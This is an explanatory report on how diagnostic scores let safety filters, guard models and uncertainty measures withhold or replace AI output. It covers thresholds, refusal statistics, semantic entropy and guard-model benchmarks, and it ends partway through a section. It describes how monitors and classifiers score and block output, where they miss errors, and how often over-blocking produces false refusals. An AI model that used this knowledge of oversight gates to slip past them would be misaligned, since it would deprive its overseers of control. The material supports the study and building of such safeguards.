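# How diagnostic scores are used to detect AI failures and to withhold or correct output

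## What is a diagnostic score, and how does it stop an output?

A diagnostic score is a number that estimates whether a generative AI model has gone wrong, for instance by producing a false answer or harmful content. A program computes the score from the model's input text, its output text, or its internal activity as it runs. A gate then compares the score with a threshold, a cut-off value that a developer has chosen, and either releases the output or intervenes, most often by replacing it with a refusal. AI companies use such gates to block dangerous material, and researchers study them as a way to withhold answers that are probably wrong. No known score separates good output from bad perfectly, so making the threshold stricter stops more failures but also blocks more good output.

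### What a generative model does

The statistician Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, defines a generative model as a way of sampling. Someone supplies an input x, say the question "How can I fix a broken lamp?". The model, which he writes p̂, gives every possible output some probability, and the system draws one output Y at random according to those probabilities:

Y ~ p̂(· | x)

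The definition covers chatbots, and equally models that turn text into images or amino acid sequences into protein structures.

For a language model, developers usually obtain p̂ by adjusting a neural network until it assigns high probability to an enormous body of existing text. This procedure rewards text for being likely, whether or not it is true or harmless. Later training can make bad outputs rarer but doesn't rule them out, and Dobriban starts from the premise that these models are not guaranteed by default to be correct, logically consistent or safe.

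Dobriban points out that removing the randomness from a language model does not prevent false answers. Language models often have a temperature setting, and at zero the same question always gets the same answer. If that answer is false, the user gets it every time. Calculators and web search help, but a sampling model's output still determines when they are called and how their results are used.

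### From request to refusal

Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for developers using its Gemini models, gives an example in which the developer has instructed the model to "Be as mean as possible" and a user asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. A filter checks Gemini's draft reply for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. In each category, it gives the draft one score from 0 to 1 for the probability of harm and another for its severity. The draft's harassment scores are 0.716 for probability and 0.308 for severity, and the filter rates both "medium". Because the developer has set the threshold at "low and above", the filter blocks the draft and returns an empty response to the developer's program with the reason "SAFETY". If the developer had chosen to block only "high" ratings, the same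 draft would have reached the user.

After a block, the program still has to show the user something. Google's *Safety settings* describes an interface that sends the program a ready-made message: "Request blocked due to safety violations (harmful content). Please modify your input and retry." On both interfaces, the adjustable filters are off by default for recent models, so a developer has to turn them on before they block anything.

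The guide also prints the ratings from another run of the same request, written in a different programming language. In that run, the harassment score is 0.0003 and the reply goes through. Google doesn't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the model sampled a milder reply, although the two runs may also come from different versions of the software.

Google's numbers are harm scores, so high values mean likely harm and the gate acts above the threshold. OpenAI's guide *Moderation* describes a free classifier for text and images whose scores run in the same direction. The classifier gives a frame from a war film 0.86 for violence, which it flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. Mozilla.ai's page *openai moderation* describes a simple gate that uses this classifier and rejects content when OpenAI has flagged it or when the highest category score exceeds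 the threshold. A safety score gives the same information in reverse, so the gate acts when the score falls *below* the threshold. On a scale from 0 to 1, a safety score can be one minus the harm score, which makes "block when harm exceeds 0.7" the same rule as "block when safety falls below 0.3". Scores for the correctness of answers mostly measure confidence and, as with safety scores, a low value is the warning.

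Dobriban gives the arrangement a general form. Choose a loss ℓ(x, y), a function that assigns a number to each pair of input and output, with high values for bad pairs. Choose a threshold τ. Draw Y from the model, and then:

- if ℓ(x, Y) ≤ τ, return Y;
- if ℓ(x, Y) > τ, return a stock message such as "Sorry I cannot answer."

The loss might be the negative of a reward function that rates the safety of replies. It might also be −log p̂(y | x), which is large when the model gave its output a low probability. With that loss and τ = 2, the gate passes an answer the model gave probability 0.5 (a loss of 0.69) and stops one it gave probability 0.01 (a loss of 4.6). Lowering τ raises the quality of the answers that pass but also means more requests are refused. A developer can choose τ by testing values on past data, or set it at a suitable quantile of past losses. Dobriban proves that the quantile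 method keeps the refusal rate under a chosen level if future requests resemble past ones.

The loss can also depend on the input alone. Dobriban remarks that if an input has a low safety score, the model can refrain from generating anything. This avoids generating a reply that nobody will see, but an input score is the same for every reply to a request, and the stubbed-toe request apparently produced both a blocked reply and a harmless one. Output scores, however, come late. When an application streams a reply to the user piece by piece, OpenAI delivers its moderation scores only once the full text exists.

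### Refusals that look alike

A user who reads "I can't help with that" cannot tell whether a gate produced the sentence or the model wrote it because its developer trained it to decline. Programs can sometimes detect the difference. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, distinguishes refusals by classifiers, which monitor the reply as it streams, from refusals that the model writes. When a classifier intervenes, a field called the stop reason is set to "refusal". In the guide's example, the reply breaks off after "Hello.." and the category is "cyber". A refusal that the model writes arrives as standard text. Anthropic's wording sometimes blurs this distinction, as when *Stop reasons and fallback* describes the classifier's label as "Claude declined to respond". That guide also advises developers to retry the request on another Claude model,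 called a fallback.

A refusal written by the model is an output Y like any other. During training, the developer has made refusals more probable for certain kinds of request, and no separate threshold is applied when the user asks. A gate does not change those probabilities. Google describes its filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour, and a block sends no feedback to the model. OpenAI warns that a refusal may itself trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content.

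Most refusals that users see on plainly harmful requests seem to come from the model itself. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and had another model, GPT-5.5, classify the results. In 77% of cases the model returned a message that did not do what the prompt asked, and in 21% it complied fully or partly. In the other 2%, a provider's safety filter returned an error. The 2% figure may be low, because Anthropic returns its classifiers' refusals as normal responses, not errors. The cause of a refusal is also hard to tell from its wording, and 23% of the models' refusals gave no reason.

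An "I don't know" differs from a refusal because it concerns what the model knows, not whether the request is acceptable. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses *abstention* for every kind of withheld answer and gives three grounds for it: nobody could answer the query as it stands, the model is too unsure of its answer, or the query or answer conflicts with human values. In this report, *refusal* means only abstention on grounds of safety or policy. An "I don't know" can come from the model or from a gate. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *abstention training*, in which the model learns when to decline, from *selective answering*, in which the model always produces an answer and a separate confidence score determines whether the user gets it.

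Knowledge-based and safety-based refusals overlap inside a model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared them using matched prompts and found a shared internal commitment to decline, with features specific to each type emerging sharply only in the final layers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) adds ambiguous questions to the comparison and also reports partly shared directions in the model's activity. Controlled single-turn prompts provide only narrow evidence, but the overlap suggests that a score based on internal activity may detect that the model is about to decline without showing why.

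Some systems abstain without using a score or estimating confidence. *Never the Number* (2026) calls this structural abstention. The designers fix in advance which forms of question the system can represent, so it cannot answer a question whose form they did not anticipate.

### Counting what a gate does

An output is either acceptable or not, and a gate either releases it or stops it, so there are four possible outcomes. This table uses invented counts for 10,000 requests, 100 of which lead to a harmful output.

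| | Gate releases the output | Gate stops the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is acceptable | Correct release (9,801) | False refusal (99) |
| Output is wrong or harmful | Missed failure (10) | Correct refusal (90) |

*Prevalence* is the share of traffic that is actually harmful or wrong, here 1%. The *flag rate* is the share of all traffic the gate acts on, rightly or wrongly, here 189 in 10,000, or 1.89%. It doesn't show how many of those actions are mistaken. *Coverage* is the share of requests that receive an answer, here 98.11% if the model itself declines nothing. This gate stops 90% of the harmful outputs and only 1% of the acceptable ones, but more than half of its refusals are false because acceptable outputs are much more common.

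To fill in such a table, somebody also has to decide which outputs are acceptable. Many people would count the blocked stubbed-toe reply as a false refusal because it wasn't aimed at anyone, but a developer who runs an app for children might not.

Zhang and colleagues pair coverage with *risk*, the share of wrong answers among those the system gives. In their example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. Across all questions, the first gives wrong answers to 0.05% and correct answers to 4.95%, while the second gives wrong answers to 8% and correct answers to 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions where its confidence was highest. Even withholding answers at random lowers the number of wrong ones, so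 a low error count means little without the coverage.

The word *calibration* has two meanings in this literature. A calibrated probability matches observed frequency, so it rains on about half the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain. Dobriban cautions that a generative model's probabilities do not have this property by default, and Google's label "probability score" does not show that about 72 in 100 replies with a score of 0.72 are harassing. Engineers also speak of calibrating a gate when they tune its threshold on held-out examples, called the *calibration set*. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of defences for Anthropic's Claude models, the researchers calibrated each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. This sets a flag rate but does not make a score of 0.8 mean an 80% chance of harm.

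A gate can work without calibrated probabilities because its decisions depend only on how the scores are ordered relative to the threshold. Squaring every score between 0 and 1, and the threshold too, leaves each decision the same. Scores need to match observed frequencies when someone wants to read them as risks and weigh those risks against a downside. The threshold needs rechecking whenever the scoring method changes. OpenAI warns developers that upgrades to its moderation model may require them to recalibrate policies that rely on its scores.

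### What the score can see

The scores a developer can compute depend on their access to the model. With *black-box* access, the developer sees only the model's inputs and outputs. They can use a *guard model*, a separate model that classifies prompts or replies as safe or unsafe, such as OpenAI's moderation classifier. They can also ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. *Grey-box* access adds some information, typically the probability p̂(Y | x), which is needed to compute the loss −log p̂(y | x). *White-box* access exposes the network itself, so the developer can apply a *probe*, a small classifier, to the model's internal activations.

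The company that runs a closed model has white-box access to it, while its customers usually have black-box access, with probabilities if the provider returns them. Anyone with suitable hardware can inspect an open-weight model. Dobriban considered internal information hard to use because the networks are so complicated, and mostly confined his review to black-box methods.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests that a very simple calculation on a model's internals can be effective against attacks. Its linear probe does little more than take a weighted sum of activations from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. With every system set to the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, attacks succeeded less often against the probe than against a very small separate classifier, and almost as rarely as against one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more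 often, a difference that the equal refusal rates on general conversation did not show.

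## Which scores reveal that an answer is likely to be wrong?

A gate usually has no correct answer to compare with the model's, so most scores for correctness measure the model's uncertainty instead. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these scores, cites evidence that language models tend to produce plausible false answers when they are uncertain. This uncertainty may show up as low probabilities or as answers that change between attempts. The scores are weakest at detecting errors that a model makes without any sign of uncertainty.

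### The probability of an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a probability that depends on the question x and on the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer y with L tokens is the product of these probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(y | x) = Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁, x)

Dobriban's loss −log p̂(y | x) is this sum with its sign reversed. Under the sum, long answers score badly just for being long. If every token has probability 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens has probability 0.59 and an answer of 50 tokens has probability 0.005. The length-normalised score divides the sum by L, so both answers score log 0.9. Perplexity, another common measure, is the exponential of minus this average.

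*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that dividing a score by the answer's length amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. This is sometimes roughly true, but the paper found little theoretical justification for it. In its experiments, the division made a large difference on CoQA, which asks questions about a supplied passage, and none on TriviaQA, which has trivia questions with very short answers.

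Averaging can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose 49 tokens in an answer have probability 0.99 and the fiftieth, the year in a date, has probability 0.1. The average log probability, converted back to a probability, is about 0.95. Some variants therefore give more weight to the tokens that directly answer the question, and others use only the lowest token probability.

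A model may also divide its probability among several phrasings of one answer, a problem that no weighting of tokens fixes. "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" can each have a low probability even if the model gives almost no probability to any other city.

### How well a score ranks answers

Researchers mostly compare scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for an uninformative score and 1 for a perfect one. Suppose three correct answers have confidences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers have 0.6 and 0.3. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

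AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, as a gate's decisions do, so a high AUROC does not mean that the scores are calibrated probabilities. Halving all five confidences, for instance, leaves AUROC at 0.83. Some scores are not even limited to the range 0 to 1. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) proposes one that can have values such as 10 or 0.4.

To turn such a score into a calibrated probability, a developer must fit a curve to examples labelled as correct or wrong. The curve converts each score into an observed frequency of correct answers. If it always rises with confidence, the ranking of answers stays the same and so does the AUROC. Because AUROC combines performance at every threshold, it is useful for choosing between scores, but it doesn't measure how many errors a gate will make at the developer's chosen threshold.

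### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a chatbot is to ask for one, for example as a number from 0 to 100. Researchers call this verbalised confidence. To compute a related score, P(True), a program shows the model the answer it has just given, asks whether it is true or false, and records the probability of the token "True". If the provider does not reveal probabilities, the program can ask the question ten times and count how often the model answers "True".

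Both scores depend on the model that may have made the mistake, and Kang and colleagues warn that self-checking can inherit that model's biases. A model that learned a common misconception during training may well endorse it when asked to check its answer. Their tests also show how much the form of the question matters. On maths word problems answered by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.833 and verbalised confidence 0.652. On trivia, verbalised confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.836 against 0.772.

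### Semantic entropy

A program can also ask a model the same question repeatedly and check whether the answers agree. When the answers are short and standard, it can count how often the most common one appears, a method called self-consistency. Free-form answers are harder to compare because different sentences can mean the same thing and a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. Their program samples several answers and compares them in pairs with a small language model trained to detect entailment, meaning that one statement follows from another. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. The program then adds up the probabilities of the answers s within each group c and computes the entropy across groups:

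P(c | x) = Σ_{s in c} P(s | x)

SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) log P(c | x)

The entropy over meanings is zero when one meaning has all the probability, and grows as the probability spreads over more meanings. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94. The first two answers mean the same thing, and grouping them under a combined probability of 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33.

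When the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, a program can count answers instead. Say ten sampled answers fall into meaning groups of 7, 2 and 1. The groups have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. Ten answers with ten different meanings have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If all ten have the same meaning, the entropy is 0, even if they are all wrong. A gate that blocks answers above some entropy threshold will therefore always pass a mistake that the model makes every time.

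Grouping introduces its own errors. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand, they found that their entailment model had classified equivalence correctly in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. A later paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The program put them in different groups and so flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

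The two papers also use different formulas to estimate the entropy. The 2023 formula averages −log P over the groups with equal weight, while the 2024 formula weights each group by its probability, as in the calculation above. For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the 2023 formula gives 1.42 and the 2024 formula gives 0.80, so a threshold that suits one would be badly wrong for the other.

### What the 2024 study found

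Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might sometimes name the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and at other times G12D, when only the random seed has changed. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently, such as those it learned from its training data.

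The main experiment used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary maths. Six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, ranging in size from 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered them. The researchers removed the supporting passages that some datasets include, because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study. For each question, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to compute the entropy, and one at temperature 0.1 as the model's best answer. GPT-4 judged whether this best answer matched the reference answer.

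Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Ordinary entropy, which does not account for shared meanings, averaged 0.691, and P(True) averaged 0.698. A probe trained to predict correctness from the model's final internal state averaged 0.687, and scored even lower when trained on questions from a different dataset.

The probe did worse than semantic entropy in this test, even though the test counted all of a model's mistakes, including the consistent ones that semantic entropy cannot detect. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations therefore make up a large part of the models' errors, since the probe could in principle have learned to detect other kinds. That inference depends on the quality of the probe, which was a plain logistic regression. In the 2025 tests by Kang and colleagues, a trained classifier that also uses internal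 states beat semantic entropy on LLaMA-3 8B, with 0.850 against 0.799 on trivia and 0.815 against 0.699 on maths. The first study's warning about unfamiliar questions still applies to such classifiers, because they learn from labelled examples.

### Scoring one answer instead of the question

Semantic entropy measures a property of the question, so every answer to that question gets the same score. When ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, an answer from the largest group and the single answer in the smallest both get 0.80, although most people would trust the first more. Lin and colleagues use *uncertainty* only for a property of the question and *confidence* for a property of one answer. They built scores of both kinds that need only the text of the answers.

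Their method samples m answers and gives each pair i and j a similarity wᵢⱼ between 0 and 1, usually the probability that one answer entails the other, averaged over both directions. Adding up an answer's similarities to all m answers, itself included, gives its degree dⱼ. Then

confidence in answer j = dⱼ / m

uncertainty of the question = Σⱼ (m − dⱼ) / m²

If similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, answers in the groups of 7, 2 and 1 have confidences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The uncertainty is 0.46, which is the average dissimilarity over all pairs. Two further scores treat the answers as points in a network whose links are the similarities. One estimates the number of meanings from the eigenvalues λₖ of a matrix called the normalised graph Laplacian:

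U = Σₖ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

This comes to exactly 3 in the example if similarities are all-or-nothing, but graded similarities can give a value between whole numbers, which suits answers such as "Olympia" and "Greece" that overlap without being equivalent. The other score, eccentricity, uses the same matrix to give each answer coordinates, and an answer far from the centre counts as doubtful.

Keeping only the half of the TriviaQA questions with the lowest uncertainty by the degree score raised LLaMA's accuracy from 62% to around 90%. The choice among these three scores mattered less than the choice of similarity measure. In one example, a model gave ten vague or irrelevant reasons why the plague in ancient Athens was so devastating. Few of them contradicted each other, so a measure based on the absence of contradiction indicated low uncertainty, while one based on entailment indicated high uncertainty.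 Neither measure can detect an error that all the samples share. At temperature zero every sample is the same, so the scores contain no information.

### Ignorance or several right answers?

Disagreement is also a poor sign of error when a question has more than one good answer. Lin and colleagues mention the question of when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. In 2023, both 2017 and 2018 were defensible answers, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. A model that has learned both facts and gives each year half the time has a semantic entropy of 0.69, the same as a model that picks between two years at random with equal probability.

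Statisticians call uncertainty from missing knowledge *epistemic* and the variety inherent in the question *aleatoric*. In the standard theory, one imagines many models with different parameters w that all fit the training data. The total entropy then splits into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average over w of H(prediction given w) + I(y; w)

The first term on the right is the spread that remains within each model, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information I measures how much the models differ from one another, which counts as epistemic uncertainty. Few people can afford to train the many large language models needed to compute I.

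The formula also explains why researchers describe semantic entropy in conflicting ways. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classes it as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which is formally correct because it measures how much a single model's answers vary. Farquhar and colleagues use it to find errors caused by lack of knowledge. Both descriptions can be right because a model that has learned little about a subject often gives varying answers. The distinction matters a great deal for open-ended requests but hardly at all for factual questions with a single answer.

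In 2024 Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed a way to separate the two with a single model, by iterative prompting. The program obtains an answer, puts it into the prompt as one possible answer, and asks again. If the model knows the subject, the suggestion should make little difference to what comes next. If it doesn't, the suggestion may pull the next answer towards itself. The score, as Kang and colleagues present it, is the mutual information of the answers in the sequence, that is, the divergence between their joint distribution Q and the product Q⊗ of their separate distributions:

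I(Q) = Σ Q(y₁, y₂) ln [ Q(y₁, y₂) / (Q(y₁) Q(y₂)) ]

The sum is over all pairs of a first and a second answer; longer sequences work the same way. If a model answers 2017 or 2018 with equal probability whatever the prompt suggests, each of the four possible pairs has probability 0.25, and the score is 0. If a model instead picks one of these years at random and then repeats it, only two pairs occur, each with probability 0.5, and the score is ln 2, or 0.69. The entropy of each single answer is 0.69 in both cases, so only the new score distinguishes them.

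But mutual information responds to any kind of dependence, so a knowledgeable model that is given 2017 and adds 2018 also scores 0.69. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, as it does with semantic entropy. The program must estimate Q from a limited number of samples, so the estimator adds small constants to the fraction's numerator and denominator to allow for answers missing from the samples. Kang and colleagues describe the method but leave it out of their experiments, so their comparison doesn't show whether it outperforms simpler scores.

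### Newer models, long answers and reasoning

Those experiments tested two models from 2024, LLaMA-3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, on up to 1,000 questions per dataset. Both models are newer than LLaMA 2 but much less capable than the systems of 2026. The table gives the AUROC of some of the scores, with LLaMA-3 8B before the slash and GPT-4o-mini after it.

| Score | Trivia | Maths word problems | Long biographies |
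|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.759 / 0.836 | 0.579 / 0.652 | 0.698 / 0.717 |
| P(True) | 0.727 / 0.772 | 0.654 / 0.833 | 0.670 / 0.658 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 / 0.813 | 0.699 / 0.735 | 0.682 / 0.681 |
| Eccentricity | 0.809 / 0.817 | 0.703 / 0.754 | 0.695 / 0.671 |
| LARS, a scorer trained on labelled answers | 0.861 / 0.852 | 0.834 / 0.840 | 0.677 / 0.640 |

Semantic entropy no longer leads clearly on any task. A method that combines several models had the highest figure, 0.933 on GPT-4o-mini's maths answers, perhaps because other models do not share all of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. On biographies, no method tested exceeded 0.717 with either model, and the trained scorer lost its advantage too.

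Long answers are hard to score because they mix true and false claims, and two samples may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The average semantic entropy of these answers separated true from false claims better than P(True) did, but P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy once the system rejected more than the most doubtful 20% of claims. The main source of error was questions that missed the point of a claim.

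Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, make the probability score harder to interpret. Once the working has ended in "so the total is 42", the answer 42 has a probability close to 1 even if the working contains a mistake. The relevant probability would add up every chain r that could lead to the answer a:

P(a | x) = Σ_r P(a, r | x)

There are too many chains to list, so UQAC, one method in the survey, uses the model's attention weights to trace back from the answer to the most important steps, and sums over a reduced set of possibilities. Sampling complete solutions and comparing their final answers estimates the same quantity more directly but takes much more compute. Kang and colleagues report no results for reasoning models, and a score's AUROC on LLaMA-3 is weak evidence of how it would perform on one.

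A model can also be asked to predict whether it can solve a problem before attempting it. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 and OLMo2 models with up to 14 billion parameters to choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. They checked each choice against five actual attempts and scored the choices by macro F1, an average over the two options that rewards choosing each one when it is right and avoiding it when it is wrong. A model that always chose to solve the problem itself could score no more than 0.5.

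On maths, the four Qwen3 models scored between 0.49 and 0.53 when asked to assess themselves, and the larger ones did no better than the smallest. The OLMo2 models scored 0.67 and 0.74. For the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, scores computed from its answers did much better than asking. The lowest token probability in one answer scored 0.76, semantic entropy over five answers 0.75, and self-consistency 0.78. Training the model to assess itself raised the score for its own prediction from 0.51 to 0.80.

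The margin over self-consistency is small, and some of it may come from how the researchers labelled the maths problems. They counted a problem as solvable if any of the five attempts was correct, so the right choice was to attempt a problem even if the model solved it only once in five tries and its answers mostly disagreed. Semantic entropy offered no advantage over simple counting here, which is unsurprising because numerical answers are easy to compare without a model of meaning.

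### The cost of repeated sampling

Generating ten extra samples takes roughly eleven times as much computation as answering a question once. If an answer is 300 tokens long, the model generates 3,300 tokens in total, and each sample from a reasoning model includes its own chain of reasoning. A provider can save time by generating the samples in parallel, but it still pays for all the computation.

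Comparing the meanings of ten answers takes at most 90 calls to the entailment model, because the answers form 45 pairs and each pair is checked in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues used an entailment model with 1.5 billion parameters and report that comparing a pair took less time than generating a single token with their main model. Long texts require more computation, because asking six questions per claim and generating three answers to each adds 18 short generations per claim, or 2,700 for the 150 claims in the biography test.

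Fewer samples may be enough, since Lin and colleagues got much of the benefit on TriviaQA with three. The temperature also matters, because very similar samples reveal little and very random ones are often wrong. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, though the 2024 study used a temperature of 1 and found the details of sampling unimportant.

Other methods avoid sampling when the system is in use. The self-assessment that Yang and colleagues trained takes about 151 tokens per question and needs no draft answer. Developers with access to a model's internals can instead train semantic entropy probes, which predict whether semantic entropy would be high. These probes need only one pass through the model, but even one that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss errors the model makes consistently, because semantic entropy misses them too.

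## Which scores reveal that content is likely to be harmful?

Uncertainty scores help to find false answers but reveal little about harm, because a model can be completely sure of a working recipe for nerve gas. What counts as harmful also depends on a written policy. Most harm scores therefore come from a classifier, either a guard model or a probe, trained on labelled examples of acceptable and unacceptable text.

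### From a written policy to a number

*ShieldGemma* (Google's ShieldGemma Team, 2024) includes the full prompt of a guard model from that year. The prompt first assigns the model the role of policy expert. It then gives the text to check and one rule, such as "No Hate Speech", with a sentence listing what the rule forbids. The final question is whether the text violates the rule, and the answer must start with "Yes" or "No".

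Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. The program that runs the guard needs only two of these, the logit of the token that means a violation ("Yes" or "unsafe") and the logit of the token that means none ("No" or "safe"):

harm score = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

If the logits are 3 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the harm score is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or about 0.88, and the safety score is about 0.12. Only the difference between the logits matters, so 13 and 11 would give the same scores.

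ShieldGemma's version of the formula has two extra settings, T and α. The temperature T divides the values before the exponential, so T = 2 halves the difference in the example and lowers the harm score to 0.73, without changing how texts rank. The small constant α pulls the score towards 0.5, most strongly when the model gives little probability to either word. For example, if "Yes" has probability 0.006 and "No" has 0.002, setting α to 0.01 lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.57. The published tests used T = 1 and α = 0, which gives the plain formula.

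### Guard models in 2026

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation to a guard with 3 billion parameters. Its prompt has separate fields for a general instruction (including how strict to be), a yes/no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the content. A developer can change the policy by writing a new question, without retraining the model.

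This only works if the guard responds to the question as well as to the text. Its training data therefore pairs the same harmful text with different questions. For example, a message about setting fire to a house while people sleep is labelled "yes" when the question is about physical violence and "no" when the question is about a related category that doesn't apply.

Shieldstral scored an F1 of 91.3% on categories drawn up separately from the training ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that violate the policy) and recall (the share of violating texts that the model flags). OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion parameters, scored 94.1%, but it takes longer because it writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

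Calvi and colleagues call Shieldstral's output a safety score, but the name is misleading because the score is the probability of "yes", which usually means the content is harmful. A "yes" can also mean the opposite, depending on how the question is worded. About 30% of the phrasings generated for image questions in training were reversed, such as "Is this image safe from violence?". A developer who switched to a reversed question and kept the old gate would block the safe images and release the violent ones.

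Applying a policy with many categories takes many questions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applied the social network Bluesky's policy by calling Shieldstral ten times for each post, once per harm label, with the full policy in every call.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard model that reads the policy in its prompt and writes one of three labels: safe, controversial or unsafe. To find controversial examples, the team trained strict and permissive versions of the guard and collected the texts that these versions labelled differently. A developer can treat "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

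Whether strict or loose mode works better depends on how strictly the test was labelled. On Aegis, a set of prompts with strict labels, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, which has more permissive labels, its F1 was 68.8% in strict mode and 81.3% in loose mode. The Qwen Team also found that doubling the proportion of safe examples in the training data made the guard more permissive about borderline texts. A harm score therefore depends partly on training data choices that the developer who sets the threshold may never see.

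Some apparent errors are disagreements about policy. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, a company's report on its own guard, reviewed 3,107 errors that an intermediate version made on benchmarks. They attributed 19% to wrong benchmark labels and 18% to differences between the benchmarks' policies and their own, counting some errors under more than one cause.

### Probability and severity

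Google's filters score how likely a text is to break a rule separately from how much damage it would do, because a text can rate high on one and low on the other. A mild insult may clearly be harassment but do little damage. A vague passage about pathogens may have only a small chance of being dangerous, but do great damage if it is.

The probability and severity ratings differ in a sample response that Google publishes for developers. Under "dangerous content", the reply has a probability of 0.95, which the filter rates "high", and a severity of 0.43, which it rates "medium". These scores indicate that the reply almost certainly belongs in the category but that its harm is moderate. In the default method of Google's programming interface, the gate blocks a reply if *either* score reaches the chosen level. It would therefore block this reply even at the most permissive blocking level, "only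 high", because of its probability.

The same reply has a hate-speech probability of 0.11, rated "negligible", and a severity of 0.28, rated "low". With the threshold at "low and above", the default method would block the reply for hate speech as well. A filter that used only probability would not block it for hate speech, and Google's web console offers only probability-based filters.

If a system blocks content when either its probability score or its severity score is too high, adding the severity score can only make the system block more. A developer who wants to release content that is probably in a harm category but mild has to turn off automatic blocking and write a separate rule for the returned scores, and Google restricts who can turn off blocking. The Qwen Team also calls its three labels severity levels, but "controversial" means that developers of different applications may disagree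 about the content, which is closer to uncertainty about the policy than to a degree of harm.

### Images

Scoring a generated image works much like scoring text. In Shieldstral, a vision encoder converts the image into a form the language model can process along with the question, and the program compares the logits of "yes" and "no" as it does for text. When an image comes with text, the training data include separate questions about the image, the text and the combination. The combination is labeled unsafe if either part is unsafe, so these labels don't teach the guard to recognize a harmless image and a harmless caption that are abusive together.

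Shieldstral had an average F1 of 83.8% on three image benchmarks, compared with 77.6% for the next-best guard. One of the benchmarks, UnsafeBench, mixes real and AI-generated images, and the average doesn't show how well Shieldstral does on generated images alone. Google has its own image guard, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025).

### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

HaloGuard 2.0 calculates a harm probability after every token of a reply, not only at the end. Its training data marks where the harmful passage starts in each harmful reply, with tokens before that point labeled "safe" and those after it "unsafe". If a reply begins with a refusal but then gives the forbidden procedure, the mark is at the start of the procedure.

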